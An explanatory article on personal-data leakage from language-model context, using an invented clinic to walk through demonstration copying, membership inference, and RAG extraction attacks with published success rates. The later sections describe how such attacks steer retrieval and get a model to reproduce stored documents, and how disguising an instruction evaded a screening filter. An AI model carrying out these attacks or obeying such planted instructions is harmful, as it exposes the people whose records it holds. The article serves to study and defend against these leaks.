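# Personal data in few-shot prompts and retrieved documents: how language models leak it and how to handle it

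## What is personal data in context, and when does repeating it become a leak?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Training gives it general abilities, while information specific to a task is supplied as text when the model is used. This text is called the context, and it can include the builder's instructions, worked examples, passages from documents, stored notes about the user, and the user's own message. Much of it is about people. An assistant that answers customers needs information about them, and an assistant that sorts someone's email has to read what their friends wrote. Some of that information reappears in the model's answers, either copied, reworded, or as a faint statistical trace. A context leak occurs when it reaches someone who should not receive it.

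### A few-shot prompt in an invented clinic

In this invented example, a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. To make the drafts sound like the clinic's nurses, the builder pasted three past messages into the prompt, each with the reply a nurse sent. In one, a patient taking sertraline, an antidepressant, wrote: "Hello, it's Ines Halvorsen, born 14 March 1979. I started sertraline 50 mg two weeks ago and I'm hardly sleeping. I drive the school bus in Ostley, so I can't be tired. Could I take it in the morning instead?" The nurse answered: "Dear Ms Halvorsen, yes, do take your sertraline in the morning. If you are still sleeping badly in two weeks, please book a call with us."

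A solved example of this kind is a demonstration, and a prompt that shows the model a few of them before the new case is a few-shot prompt. From the three demonstrations, the model picks up the clinic's tone, the usual length of a reply and the habit of offering a follow-up call. This is in-context learning. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model is not trained further, and the examples work only by being part of the text from which it predicts. Much of the appeal is that a typical set holds five to fifty examples, while methods that adjust the model need thousands or more. The paper also lists everyday uses in which one person's data helps with another person's case, such as a model that reads past customer conversations to help a new customer, or one that draws on several clients' financial reports to write the next client's.

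The arithmetic of text generation shows why the lesson and the patient are hard to keep apart. For each position in the answer, the model computes a probability for every token it could write and then picks one. Let x be the new message, C the demonstrations, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

p(y | x, C) = p(y₁ | x, C) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, C) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, C) × …

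C appears in every factor, so each token of the next patient's reply depends partly on Ms Halvorsen's birth date and dose, even if the reply has nothing to do with her. The effect on any one token may be tiny. But the prompt is a single run of text, and the builder cannot mark her name as "for style only" to remove it from the calculation.

### How a search step adds documents

The three demonstrations are the same for every patient. The clinic also keeps several thousand letters from hospitals and specialists, far too many to paste into a prompt, so the assistant looks up the ones that seem relevant to each message. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), joint guidance from Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, describes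 how these systems are usually built.

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each letter into passages, called chunks. A separate embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. A vector database stores the vectors with their passages. When a patient writes in, the same embedding model turns the message into a vector, and the search component finds the stored vectors closest to it. The system adds the matching passages to the prompt, and the language model writes its answer from the expanded prompt.

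Suppose that Peter Lund, another patient, asks whether his new blood pressure tablet could be spoiling his sleep. The nearest passages may well include his own cardiologist's letter, but they may also include a psychiatrist's letter about Ms Halvorsen, who also slept badly after a new prescription. Distance in the database measures only similarity of meaning, so the system has to check separately who may read each passage. Splitting documents into passages can make that check harder. The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that passages of a fixed length can separate text that belongs together. In a medical letter, the name often stands at the top and the diagnosis three paragraphs down, so a passage can enter the prompt with no sign of which patient it describes.

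The clinic may not know what it has put into the store, either. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) point out that people often leave personal details in documents without realising that a system will later index the files.

### Data in context and data memorised in training

Language models can also reveal personal data from their training, a problem easily confused with leaks from context. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) defines memorisation as a model's retaining information tied to specific training examples instead of general patterns. Researchers have extracted training text word for word, including personal details, and information may remain recoverable even when a safeguard blocks exact copies. Whether a model has memorised any given record is uncertain, and finding out takes work. In contrast,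 the whole of Ms Halvorsen's message is certain to be in the context, letter for letter, each time the assistant writes.

In return, the clinic keeps control over the data. If a letter gives the wrong dose, the clinic can correct it, and the next answer will draw on the corrected version. The clinic can also delete the letter or withhold it from staff who don't need it. The Datenschutzkonferenz emphasizes that the system assembles the enlarged prompt afresh for every question and leaves the model unchanged, whereas nobody can set which users may access which facts inside a trained model. For this reason, the German authorities accept that a RAG system can process even health data, provided that it meets the legal requirements and nobody trains the model on the data.

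The clinic has that control only over the copies it knows about. Prompts and answers also end up in logs, conversation histories and caches, as Bodea and colleagues note, and a later query can retrieve them. Someone pasted Ms Halvorsen's message into the clinic's prompt template by hand as a demonstration, so deleting her record from the patient database would not remove that copy. The Datenschutzkonferenz also warns that a model may link retrieved facts about a person with something it learned about the same person in training, and the answer won't necessarily show this.

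### Which parts of the message are personal data

*CHAPTER I General provisions* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone can single them out "directly or indirectly", for example by a name, a number, or factors specific to their physical, economic or social identity. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that EU member states want to keep this definition while they renegotiate parts of the law.

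A direct identifier, such as a full name, an email address or a national identity number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier does so only when combined with others. Ms Halvorsen's name is a direct identifier, while her birth date, job and town are indirect because other people share each of them. Together they may still identify her, since a small town may have only one school bus driver born on 14 March 1979. Her prescription doesn't identify anyone, but it is the most sensitive detail in the message. It counts as personal data because it relates to her and the rest of the text shows who she is.

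So the builder could not make the demonstration harmless by removing the name. Anyone in Ostley who read about the sleepless school bus driver on sertraline would know who she was. Whether the law would still treat the shortened text as personal data is a separate question, which depends on who could identify her and by what means.

### Why the same sentence can be an answer or a leak

Ms Halvorsen's dose has to travel. Her doctor needs it, her pharmacist needs it, and she may well ask for it herself, so a rule that medication must never appear in an answer would make the assistant useless for much of its work. A test that fits the case better is contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed in order to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. It ties privacy to the norms of particular social settings: the gathering of information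 has to suit the setting, and so does its further distribution. (The "context" in the theory's name is a setting such as health care or schooling, and has nothing to do with the text in a model's prompt.)

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information passes. Those terms may be that the recipient keeps the information in confidence, that the subject consents, that the law requires the transfer, or that someone pays for it. On this view, privacy means that information flows in line with the norms, not that it stays secret, and Nissenbaum expressly declines to treat every collection or leakage of data as a harm. If a description of a flow omits one of the five elements, different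 people will read it differently.

Suppose the assistant writes, "Ines Halvorsen takes 50 mg of sertraline a day." The sender, the subject and the type of information are fixed. The sentence is a good answer if the reader is Ms Halvorsen, who has mislaid her prescription, or the clinic's duty doctor, who receives it in confidence to treat her. It is a leak if it goes to Peter Lund or to the bus company, and in the second case she could lose the job. The recipient's role matters more than their name. If the duty doctor is Ms Halvorsen's sister-in-law and looks up the dose out of curiosity, the flow is no longer proper, even though the recipient is the same person.

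Nissenbaum accepts that health care providers may sometimes share information against a patient's wishes, for instance to help officials contain a disease. She also argues that confidentiality benefits more than the individual patient, because patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which makes medicine less effective for everyone.

An assistant adds recipients that a letter between doctors does not have. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve disabled adults in the United States about what they tell systems such as ChatGPT. The participants considered the same disclosure to two recipients, an assistant that does not look down on them and a company that keeps their data, and applied opposite norms to them. Stored memory also changed the terms of the disclosure, because the assistant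 kept a remark made once, for one task, and applied it everywhere. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but the distinction between the two recipients also applies in the clinic. Ms Halvorsen wrote to get advice about her sleep, not to supply an example for answering strangers, and if the language model runs on an outside company's servers, her message goes to that company with every prompt. By the theory's standard, the builder may have broken a norm before the assistant repeats any of her message. A context leak is the narrower event in which her data reaches the wrong reader through an answer.

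Applying the theory requires knowing the norms of the setting, and Nissenbaum concedes that long-standing norms may simply be the ones that suit the powerful. Taheri and colleagues cite a complaint that much research on language models uses the theory's five elements as a checklist and pays little attention to the communities whose norms are at issue.

### Four ways the data can get out

Leaks also differ in what the recipient does to cause them, so a defence that stops one kind may do nothing against another.

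A model can repeat personal data by accident, without anyone trying to extract it. Peter Lund asks about his blood pressure tablet, and the draft reply begins "Dear Ms Halvorsen" or advises him to take his sertraline in the morning, because the model has copied a detail from an example in its prompt. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) documents such copying in small models whose task was to replace personal details with invented ones. Assistants can also bring up stored memories where they are irrelevant. The interviewer in the study by Taheri and colleagues, who is disabled, found that an assistant had inserted a remembered fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

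Lund, a curious user with no technical skill and no harmful intent, asks what examples the assistant works from, or whether other patients have slept badly on new tablets. The search step is well suited to answering the second question, because it can fetch other patients' letters.

A deliberate attacker knows what to look for and can try many times. Bodea and colleagues list the main methods, including prompts written to make the system reproduce its documents and instructions hidden in text that the system will process. Another is membership inference, working out from the answers whether a particular record is in the store. Suppose Ms Halvorsen's former husband wants to know whether the clinic holds a psychiatrist's letter about her. Reliably confirming that it does would be a serious disclosure, even if the assistant quoted nothing from the letter.

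The remaining case is an observer who sees only ordinary outputs, none of which mentions the secret. These outputs can still leak it, because C appears in every factor of the product above. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN into a model's instructions and asked for ten random even numbers. From a single list, they could tell which of four PINs was in the instructions, or that none was, 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They needed a copy of the model to do this, but Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that doesn't in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. Their adversary practises on the public model with made-up secrets, then sends the target harmless requests and reads the replies. They call this adversary passive, whereas an active one writes prompts that make the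 model encode the secret. The passive adversary recovered 82% of four-digit secrets exactly from Claude Opus 4.6, while two of the eight models tested leaked nothing usable at that length.

In the experiments in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models given a secret word wrote stories that never mentioned it, but a reader could sometimes infer the word from the theme without statistical analysis.

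The danger to the clinic from such an observer is real but harder to estimate. The experiments with numbers relied on secrets of a known length, and Fairoze and colleagues found that their method works only where the instructions single out a particular value for protection, which a nurse's old reply does not do. They also inferred facts such as health conditions from the routine answers of an assistant with stored memories, but much less reliably than they recovered digits. A filter that scans outgoing messages for Ms Halvorsen's name would catch the misaddressed greeting to Peter Lund, but it would not stop this kind of observer, because the messages involved would not contain her name.

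## Why do models repeat their few-shot examples, and what can a user learn about them?

The demonstrations are there to make the clinic's assistant continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt, and a patient's name can be part of that pattern. This is why the assistant greets Peter Lund as "Ms Halvorsen". The model's sensitivity to the demonstrations also exposes them to membership inference.

### How a model finds a pattern and continues it

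Models find earlier patterns through attention. Each layer contains attention heads, and for every position in the text, each head compares that position with the earlier ones and brings forward information from those that match best. The comparison covers the whole context, so while the assistant writes to Lund, it can draw on the old messages at the top of the prompt as well as the one he has sent.

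*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argues that some attention heads, called induction heads, copy from earlier in the context. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, these heads raise the probability of B. They can repeat arbitrary sequences, so they can copy even a rare surname.

The copying takes two steps, which *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies in a model with only two attention layers. In the first layer, the position that holds B receives information about the token just before it, A. In the second layer, the position of the new A attends to the position that carries this information, and the model predicts the token there, B, as the next token. A single layer could not do this, because B's position starts with no information about A for the later A to match. Ordinary attention heads learn this procedure during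 training.

In the clinic's prompt, all three nurses' replies start with "Dear". Once the assistant has written "Dear" to Lund, the induction heads match it to each earlier "Dear" and raise the probability of whatever came next, including "Ms". This competes with a more abstract pattern, in which the reply greets whoever wrote the message. If Lund signed his name, "Mr Lund" fits that pattern and should be the more likely continuation. But if he didn't sign, the prompt contains the three names from the example replies and not his.

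Each token depends on those before it, so one copied word makes further copying more likely. Suppose the model picks "Ms". If Ms Halvorsen is the only "Ms" in the demonstrations, "Halvorsen" is the obvious continuation. The draft then begins exactly as her nurse's reply did, and that reply continued "yes, do take your sertraline in the morning".

The first evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning was indirect. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts that Olsson and colleagues studied small models of one to three layers. The heads appeared in training just as the models became better at using context, and removing the heads made them worse at it. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which does not directly test whether it can solve a task from examples. *Induction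 Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports a more direct test on larger models. In Llama-3-8B, blocking only the copying pattern in 1% of the induction heads lowered performance about as much as disabling those heads entirely.

A rival explanation gives the main role to function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task. The difference matters for privacy because a summary such as "answer warmly and offer a call" could leave out Ms Halvorsen's name, whereas nothing about copying tokens would make a model treat her name differently from "Dear".

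### Copying an example instead of applying the rule

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) define copying bias as a model's tendency to give a wrong answer that is one of the answers in its demonstrations. In their example, the prompt pairs "New York" with 2 and "Lyon" with 1, the numbers of vowels, and then gives "Florida". The right answer is 3, so a model that answers 2 or 1 has apparently copied. They tested three small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on converting words to lower case, plurals and "-ing" forms. Most of the errors matched an answer in the demonstrations, which a wrong plural, for example, would rarely do by chance.

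*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a task where copying and following the rule give different answers. Each prompt defines endings for invented words. In one prompt, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt shows that one big zud is "zud-or-um" and asks for the word for many big wugs. Following the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

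Of the 17 models compared, six gave the copy at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it 30% or less, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. Training mattered more. In OLMo-2-7B, the requested meaning replaced the nearest example as the main influence on the answer somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, but the model could not write the correct form unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

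When Yang and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty on the heads that favoured the copied ending, those heads stopped attending to it, but the model still never produced the correct form. So even if a builder could turn off copying in the clinic's assistant, the assistant might still greet Lund incorrectly.

### The "Alice Johnson" failure

In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar describe a model repeating names from its few-shot examples, a problem they found while building a tool that replaces personal details with invented ones. For names, addresses and dates, the tool asks a small language model, Bonsai-1.7B, to suggest the replacement. The prompt contains three demonstrations, each pairing a "real" value with a fake one, followed by the value to replace.

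In a pilot run, every prompt contained the same three demonstrations. The model returned "Alice Johnson", the fake name from the first demonstration, for the Chinese name Yang Juan, the Japanese name Yamada Taro and the German name Müller-Schulz. It replaced a Chinese address with "123 Main Street, Boston MA 02101", also from the demonstrations, and the date 11-Jul-1998 with 03/15/1985, which is in a different format. The model copied from the demonstrations very often when the input did not resemble them. It is unclear which languages the demonstrations were in, because the paper describes them once as all English and once as one English, one Japanese and one Spanish.

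Sadani and Kumar first suspected compression. Bonsai-1.7B stores each parameter in about one bit so that it can run on an ordinary processor, which might have damaged its ability to follow instructions. They gave five of the failed prompts to Ternary-Bonsai-1.7B, a version that uses about 1.58 bits per parameter, and its outputs matched character for character. They concluded that the prompt was at fault, not the compression. But the test shows only that the one-bit format was not the cause, because the two models share the same underlying design and are both extremely compressed. Ruling out heavy compression in general would require testing the uncompressed model, which they did not report doing.

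Their remedy was to vary the demonstrations. The program guesses the language of the input, or the format of a date, and picks three demonstrations from a matching pool of four to eight. It bases the choice on a calculation from the input, so the same name always gets the same three demonstrations, while different names get different ones. With this change, the program replaced Yang Juan with Li Wei and Müller-Schulz with Anna Becker. It replaced the Japanese name with a Chinese one because it treats names written only in Chinese characters as Chinese.

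Sadani and Kumar report that all 482 requests then succeeded, but that figure is weak evidence about copying. Their automatic check rejected a reply if it was empty, consisted only of punctuation, or repeated the input, so a name copied from a demonstration would pass. In the pilot run, too, none of the 509 replies had repeated its input.

Across 160 English documents with 274 mentions of people, the model used only 10 different names, while a conventional random generator used 31. The model's five most frequent names all appeared word for word in the pool of demonstrations, on the "real" side of the pairs, which held the names it was supposed to replace. The new prompt had ended the absurd mismatches, but the model was still copying from the demonstrations, and the copies now looked plausible.

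The people in the demonstrations were invented, so no one's privacy was harmed. If the builder had written the demonstrations from the clinic's files, the anonymisation tool would have inserted real patients' names into other patients' documents.

### Do larger models copy too?

The experiment on substitute names covers one small, heavily compressed model and a closely related one. Sadani and Kumar think a larger or less compressed model might follow the instruction better, but they tested none. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some models copy much less than others and that a builder cannot tell which ones from their size.

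In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a bigger model by putting 32, 64 or 128 rows of a real table into a prompt and asking for the same number of artificial rows. People use this technique to share data without sharing anyone's actual record. The researchers then counted the single-character changes needed to turn a real row into the nearest artificial one. If the model had copied nothing, rows from the prompt should have been no closer to its output than other rows of the same table.

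On average over 35 tables, the row from the prompt was the closer of the two about 63% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B and 54% with GPT-4o mini, where chance would give 50%. The rate varied widely between tables, and was 97% in the 20 runs where Llama leaked most. Strings of digits had carried over from real rows into artificial ones, even when the rows as a whole looked different.

Ward and colleagues attribute Llama's greater leakage to its size, but the evidence is weak because they compared so few models and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini. Both models are also well behind those now in use. Fairoze and colleagues attacked newer commercial models, but they tried to extract protected numbers, not demonstrations. We therefore don't yet know how often the strongest current models would put a name from a demonstration into someone else's letter, though the older results give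 a builder reason to test for it.

### What a yes or no can reveal

A user can also learn about the demonstrations without getting the model to repeat them. Suppose the clinic has a second assistant that sorts messages to its HIV service into "urgent" and "routine". Its prompt contains four old messages from patients of that service, each with the correct label. One is from Daniel Osei: "I forgot last night's tablet. Should I take two today?" Osei sent it from a computer at work, and his employer has found the message.

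The message doesn't mention any illness, and many people could have written it. But if the employer can establish that it is one of the four demonstrations, and knows which service the assistant belongs to, he learns that Osei is a patient there. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses health care as its example for the same reason. If the demonstrations all come from patients with a particular condition, membership discloses the condition. If the four messages came from patients of every kind, membership would reveal only that Osei had once written to the clinic.

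The attacker must already have the record, so he sometimes has little left to learn. Ms Halvorsen's message names her drug, for example, so anyone holding a copy knows what she takes. The attack is dangerous when all the demonstrations have something in common that the record itself does not state.

To find out, the employer relies on the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to a label. A model tends to be more confident about a message that is already in its prompt together with the right label, much as one would expect if attention finds the earlier copy and continues it. Suppose the assistant reports its probabilities, and these are what it gives to the correct label for fourteen messages:

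| Messages | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| Four in the prompt | 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.81 |
| Ten not in the prompt | 0.94, 0.88, 0.85, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52 |

The employer can get figures like those in the second row by sending messages he has made up. If he then sets the threshold at 0.90, he identifies three of the four shown messages, a true-positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the ten others, a false-positive rate of 10%. At 0.95, he flags none of the ten others but identifies only two of the four shown messages. If Osei's message scores 0.96, it exceeds both thresholds.

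Researchers often summarize such a test with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen shown record scores higher than a randomly chosen unshown one. Here the shown message scores higher in 36 of the 40 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

### How well the test works

In *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote 1,000 prompts with four demonstrations each, for tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, and kept the 50 that worked best. For each prompt, they compared the model's confidence on the four demonstrations with its confidence on the rest of the dataset.

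The average AUC on film reviews was 0.72. With one false positive allowed per thousand records that were not in the prompt, the test identified 13.7% of the demonstrations for film reviews and 22.2% for news articles, but only 1.9% for question classification. Results also varied greatly between prompts, as expected with only four demonstrations in each.

Whether 22.2% is a threat depends on what the attacker already suspects, because the test is much better at confirming a suspicion about one person than at searching an archive. If Osei's employer had 10,000 messages from the clinic and no idea which four were in the prompt, the test would flag about eleven, and only about one of those would be right. But if he had only Osei's message, and already had reason to think there was a one-in-ten chance that it was in the prompt, a positive result would raise that chance to about 96%.

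Duan and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning, in which further training adjusts a model to the task. At similar task accuracy and the same rate of false accusations, the test identified a share of the prompt records at least five times as large as that of the fine-tuning records. This comparison is useful to a builder who needs a certain accuracy and has to choose a method. It does not show that the same data is more exposed in a prompt, because fine-tuning typically used far more records (512 for the news articles, against four in the prompt), so each one had less influence on the model.

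A service can block this test by returning only text, without probabilities, but Wen and colleagues showed that other tests work on text alone. One of their methods gave the model the opening words of a record and measured how closely its continuation resembled the original. Another repeatedly paired the record with a wrong label and measured how long the model kept giving the right one, since a model whose prompt contains the correct label is less likely to change its answer. They ran 500 trials for each setting, each with one record from the prompt and one from outside it.

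Wen and colleagues tested the second method on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that held a single demonstration. On two of three datasets, it told the two apart with an advantage over guessing of more than 95%, where zero is chance and 100% is perfect, so over 97% of the answers were right. Against GPT-3.5, then a leading commercial model, asking whether it had seen the record worked little better than guessing, but the attack still reached an advantage of more than 60% on one dataset.

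More demonstrations weakened the attack. With six demonstrations in the prompt, the advantage against GPT-3.5 in one experiment was 27.6% for the first and 21.6% for the third. Those in the middle were often the least exposed, perhaps because models tend to make less use of the middle of a long text. The headline figures are for prompts with one demonstration, which are less common than prompts with several. Newer versions of GPT-3.5 were not consistently safer. Over about a year, some attacks became weaker and another became stronger.

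Later work on tables also found that attacks become less effective as the prompt includes more examples. *Risk In Context* (Byun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tried a range of attacks on synthetic rows and kept the strongest. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average AUC fell from 0.713 with 32 real rows in the prompt to 0.625 with 128. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 0.617 to 0.563. People usually work from examples in a prompt because they have little data, which is also when the exposure is greatest.

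The findings conflict on whether larger models leak more. Duan and colleagues found that a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters leaked more than the one with 1.5 billion, and suggested that larger models generalise better and depend less on the particular examples. In the tables, however, the 70-billion-parameter Llama leaked most. The experiments differ in task, attack and generation of model, and none isolates the effect of size across the range of models that builders now choose from.

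### When a search step chooses the demonstrations

Duan and Wen and their colleagues studied prompts with fixed demonstrations. Many systems instead fetch the most similar solved examples from a large store for each new question. The size of the store may make this seem safer than it is. If the clinic picked three demonstrations at random from 10,000 old messages, Osei's would be in the prompt for only three questions in every 10,000.

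Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* that choosing examples by similarity lets a user make a particular example much more likely to appear in the prompt. If the employer sends Osei's message, the search fetches the stored copy because it is the closest match. A paraphrase will usually retrieve it too.

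Their experiments used systems that answer questions about a document, with one fetched demonstration per prompt. One attack sends only the beginning of a document, along with a question whose answer comes later. A system without the full text should be unable to answer, so if it answers correctly, the search has probably fetched the rest. On news articles, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the attack reached an AUC of 0.887 even though the attacker had only a paraphrase. It identified 26.5% of the stored documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack was less effective against a 7-billion-parameter Gemma. It also needs many requests for a long document, though each looks like an innocent question with the text cut short.

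One defence is to limit how much each record can influence the answer. Duan and colleagues ran the model several times, with different demonstrations each time, and averaged the results, so a record could affect only one run. The average AUC fell below 0.55 on every dataset with 16 runs, and classification also became more accurate with the full 50, but this method requires running the model many times for each answer. Kulkarni and colleagues adapted it to written answers by having the model compose its reply from the words most common across several drafts. In most cases this reduced the share of records found at low false-positive rates, by up to a factor of five.

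Averaging makes the attacks these researchers tried less successful, but it sets no limit on what a better attack could achieve. Differential privacy is meant to provide one, and *ContextLeak* (2025) measures how much private in-context learning methods leak in practice.

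## How does personal data escape from retrieved documents?

The clinic's builder picked the three demonstrations by hand and can read all of them, but nobody has read all of the several thousand letters that the assistant searches, and each new message can bring a different few into the prompt. Bodea and colleagues found that many papers mention leaks from such systems, but few specify which kind. For the clinic, it helps to distinguish three kinds. The search may fetch a letter that the user has no right to see. It may fetch a letter that the user is allowed to see but that also describes other people. Or someone may deliberately question the assistant to copy as much of the collection as possible.

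### A letter the user has no right to see

Peter Lund's question about his tablet and his sleep can fetch the psychiatrist's letter about Ms Halvorsen because the search ranks passages only by how close their meaning is to the question. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, gives the standard ranking formula, which has no term for the person asking. Lund and the duty doctor would get the same passages if they typed the same words.

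Setting a stricter similarity threshold for retrieved passages helps somewhat. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, found that their attack on RAG systems extracted less when the search did this. But a stricter threshold only removes loosely related text, and a letter about a patient who slept badly after a new prescription closely matches Lund's question.

The assistant's own access makes matters worse, because it has to be able to open every patient's letters in case that patient writes next. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with narrow permissions gets it to use its wider permissions for them. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration of this in which Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, revealed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

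In early 2026, Copilot also bypassed restrictions that customers had set. Companies can label an email as confidential and create rules that stop the assistant from processing it. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails despite active labels and rules. The bug came to light on 21 January. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes Microsoft's notice to customers confirming the fault, and adds that the bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox. Microsoft has since released a fix.

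Whether this was a leak depends on who read the summaries. According to TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*, Microsoft maintained that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". GMX reports that a Microsoft spokesperson described the emails as ones the users had written themselves. If so, no personal data reached the wrong reader, and the incident was not a context leak. It still breached the terms on which people had shared the information. A sent email often includes the message it replies to, and whoever wrote that message may have relied on the label to keep it away from an AI system. The bug also shows that a label protects a document only if the search step enforces it.

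### A permitted letter about several people

Suppose the local hospital sends the clinic a weekly report with the blood test results of six patients, including Lund. The clinic files the report under all six names. When Lund asks about his potassium level, the search correctly fetches the page with his result, but that page also contains the other five patients' results. The assistant may mention that "two patients tested on the same day had similar values", or give Lund another patient's result as his own. A check on who may open the file would not prevent this, because the clinic has listed Lund as someone allowed to open it.

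A letter about only one patient can cause the same problem. For example, Lund's cardiologist might have noted in a letter about Lund that Lund's brother has an inherited heart condition. If the brother has told only his doctors, Lund should not learn about it from the assistant.

Builders usually want faithful answers, meaning ones that stay close to the retrieved text, because that keeps the model from inventing facts. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a test bench for attacks on RAG systems and found that the designs with more faithful answers also leaked more. When they added a component that summarised the passages before the model answered, leakage fell considerably, but so did faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues also tried summarising, but it made little difference to their attack. Both teams measured deliberate extraction, so the clinic can't use their results to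 estimate how often an honest question about potassium would reveal someone else's result.

The clinic can prevent the easy cases by splitting the hospital's report into one passage per patient before indexing it, so that each passage has its own list of permitted readers. The remark about the brother is harder to handle because it is part of Lund's medical history and the cardiologist needs it there.

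### Questions meant to draw out the collection

The third kind of leak requires only an ordinary user's account, since the attacker just sends messages and reads the replies. Each message has to steer the search to passages the attacker has not yet seen and get the model to reproduce them.

Zeng and colleagues showed in *The Good and the Bad* (2024) that this attack works. Each message in the attack had one part for the search and another for the model, as Tran and colleagues explain. When Zeng and colleagues knew nothing about a collection, they used random text from the web for the first part. Qi and colleagues, in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), similarly exploited the model's tendency to follow instructions to obtain documents word for word. Unlike these two attacks, later ones adapt to the replies. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) explores a collection by keyword, and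 *RAG-Thief* (2024) uses the text it has already obtained to find more.

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang and colleagues ran these four attacks and two others under the same conditions, with 200 messages per attack. They tested six main models on four collections, covering science, medicine, finance and the emails of employees at the energy company Enron. Their score is the number of different passages leaked, as a percentage of the most that 200 messages could have fetched. A score of 100% would mean that every message brought out a full set of new passages, not that the attacker had copied the whole collection. The table gives the scores for the Enron emails with three of the models, averaged over three system designs without defences.

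| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Good and the Bad* | 72.3% | 69.5% | 0.1% |
| *Follow My Instruction*, with newly generated questions | 69.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| *Pirates of the RAG* | 88.3% | 83.2% | 6.8% |
| *RAG-Thief* | 44.4% | 3.3% | 64.4% |
| *Silent Leaks* | 23.2% | 15.4% | 1.0% |

No attack works best against every model. Zhang and colleagues explain most of the variation by multiplying the share of messages that get the model to reproduce something by the share of possible new passages that the search fetches. For the attack from *The Good and the Bad* on Gemini 3 Flash, these were 88.5% and 87.4%, which gives 77%, close to the observed 72.3%. With DeepSeek-V3, the search fetched almost as many new passages (85.7%), but the model reproduced text in response to only 0.2% of the messages. The retrieved emails were in the prompt in both cases,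 so the difference in leakage came from how each model responded to the attacker's instruction.

Among the models tested, those that followed instructions better also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58). Replacing a model with a more capable one may therefore increase the risk, even if nothing else changes. But the correlation is moderate and based on only a few models.

*Silent Leaks* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to extract the same information through questions that look ordinary. It scored between 1.0% and 30.6% across all the models and collections in *LeakDojo*, well below the best attacks. These scores probably understate the harm, because Zhang and colleagues counted a passage as leaked only if the answer repeated at least roughly half of its wording. An answer that paraphrased Ms Halvorsen's diagnosis might not count.

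The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary-looking questions are harder to block. On the financial collection with DeepSeek-V3, Zhang and colleagues had another model screen each incoming message for signs of an attack. The score for *Silent Leaks* fell from 13.6% to 0.3%, so the version they tested did not pass as ordinary. The score for the attack in *Follow My Instruction* also fell, from 57.5% to 0.2%. But when they disguised that attack's instruction as part of a harmless task, its score with the screen in place rose to 59.6%, slightly higher than with no defence.

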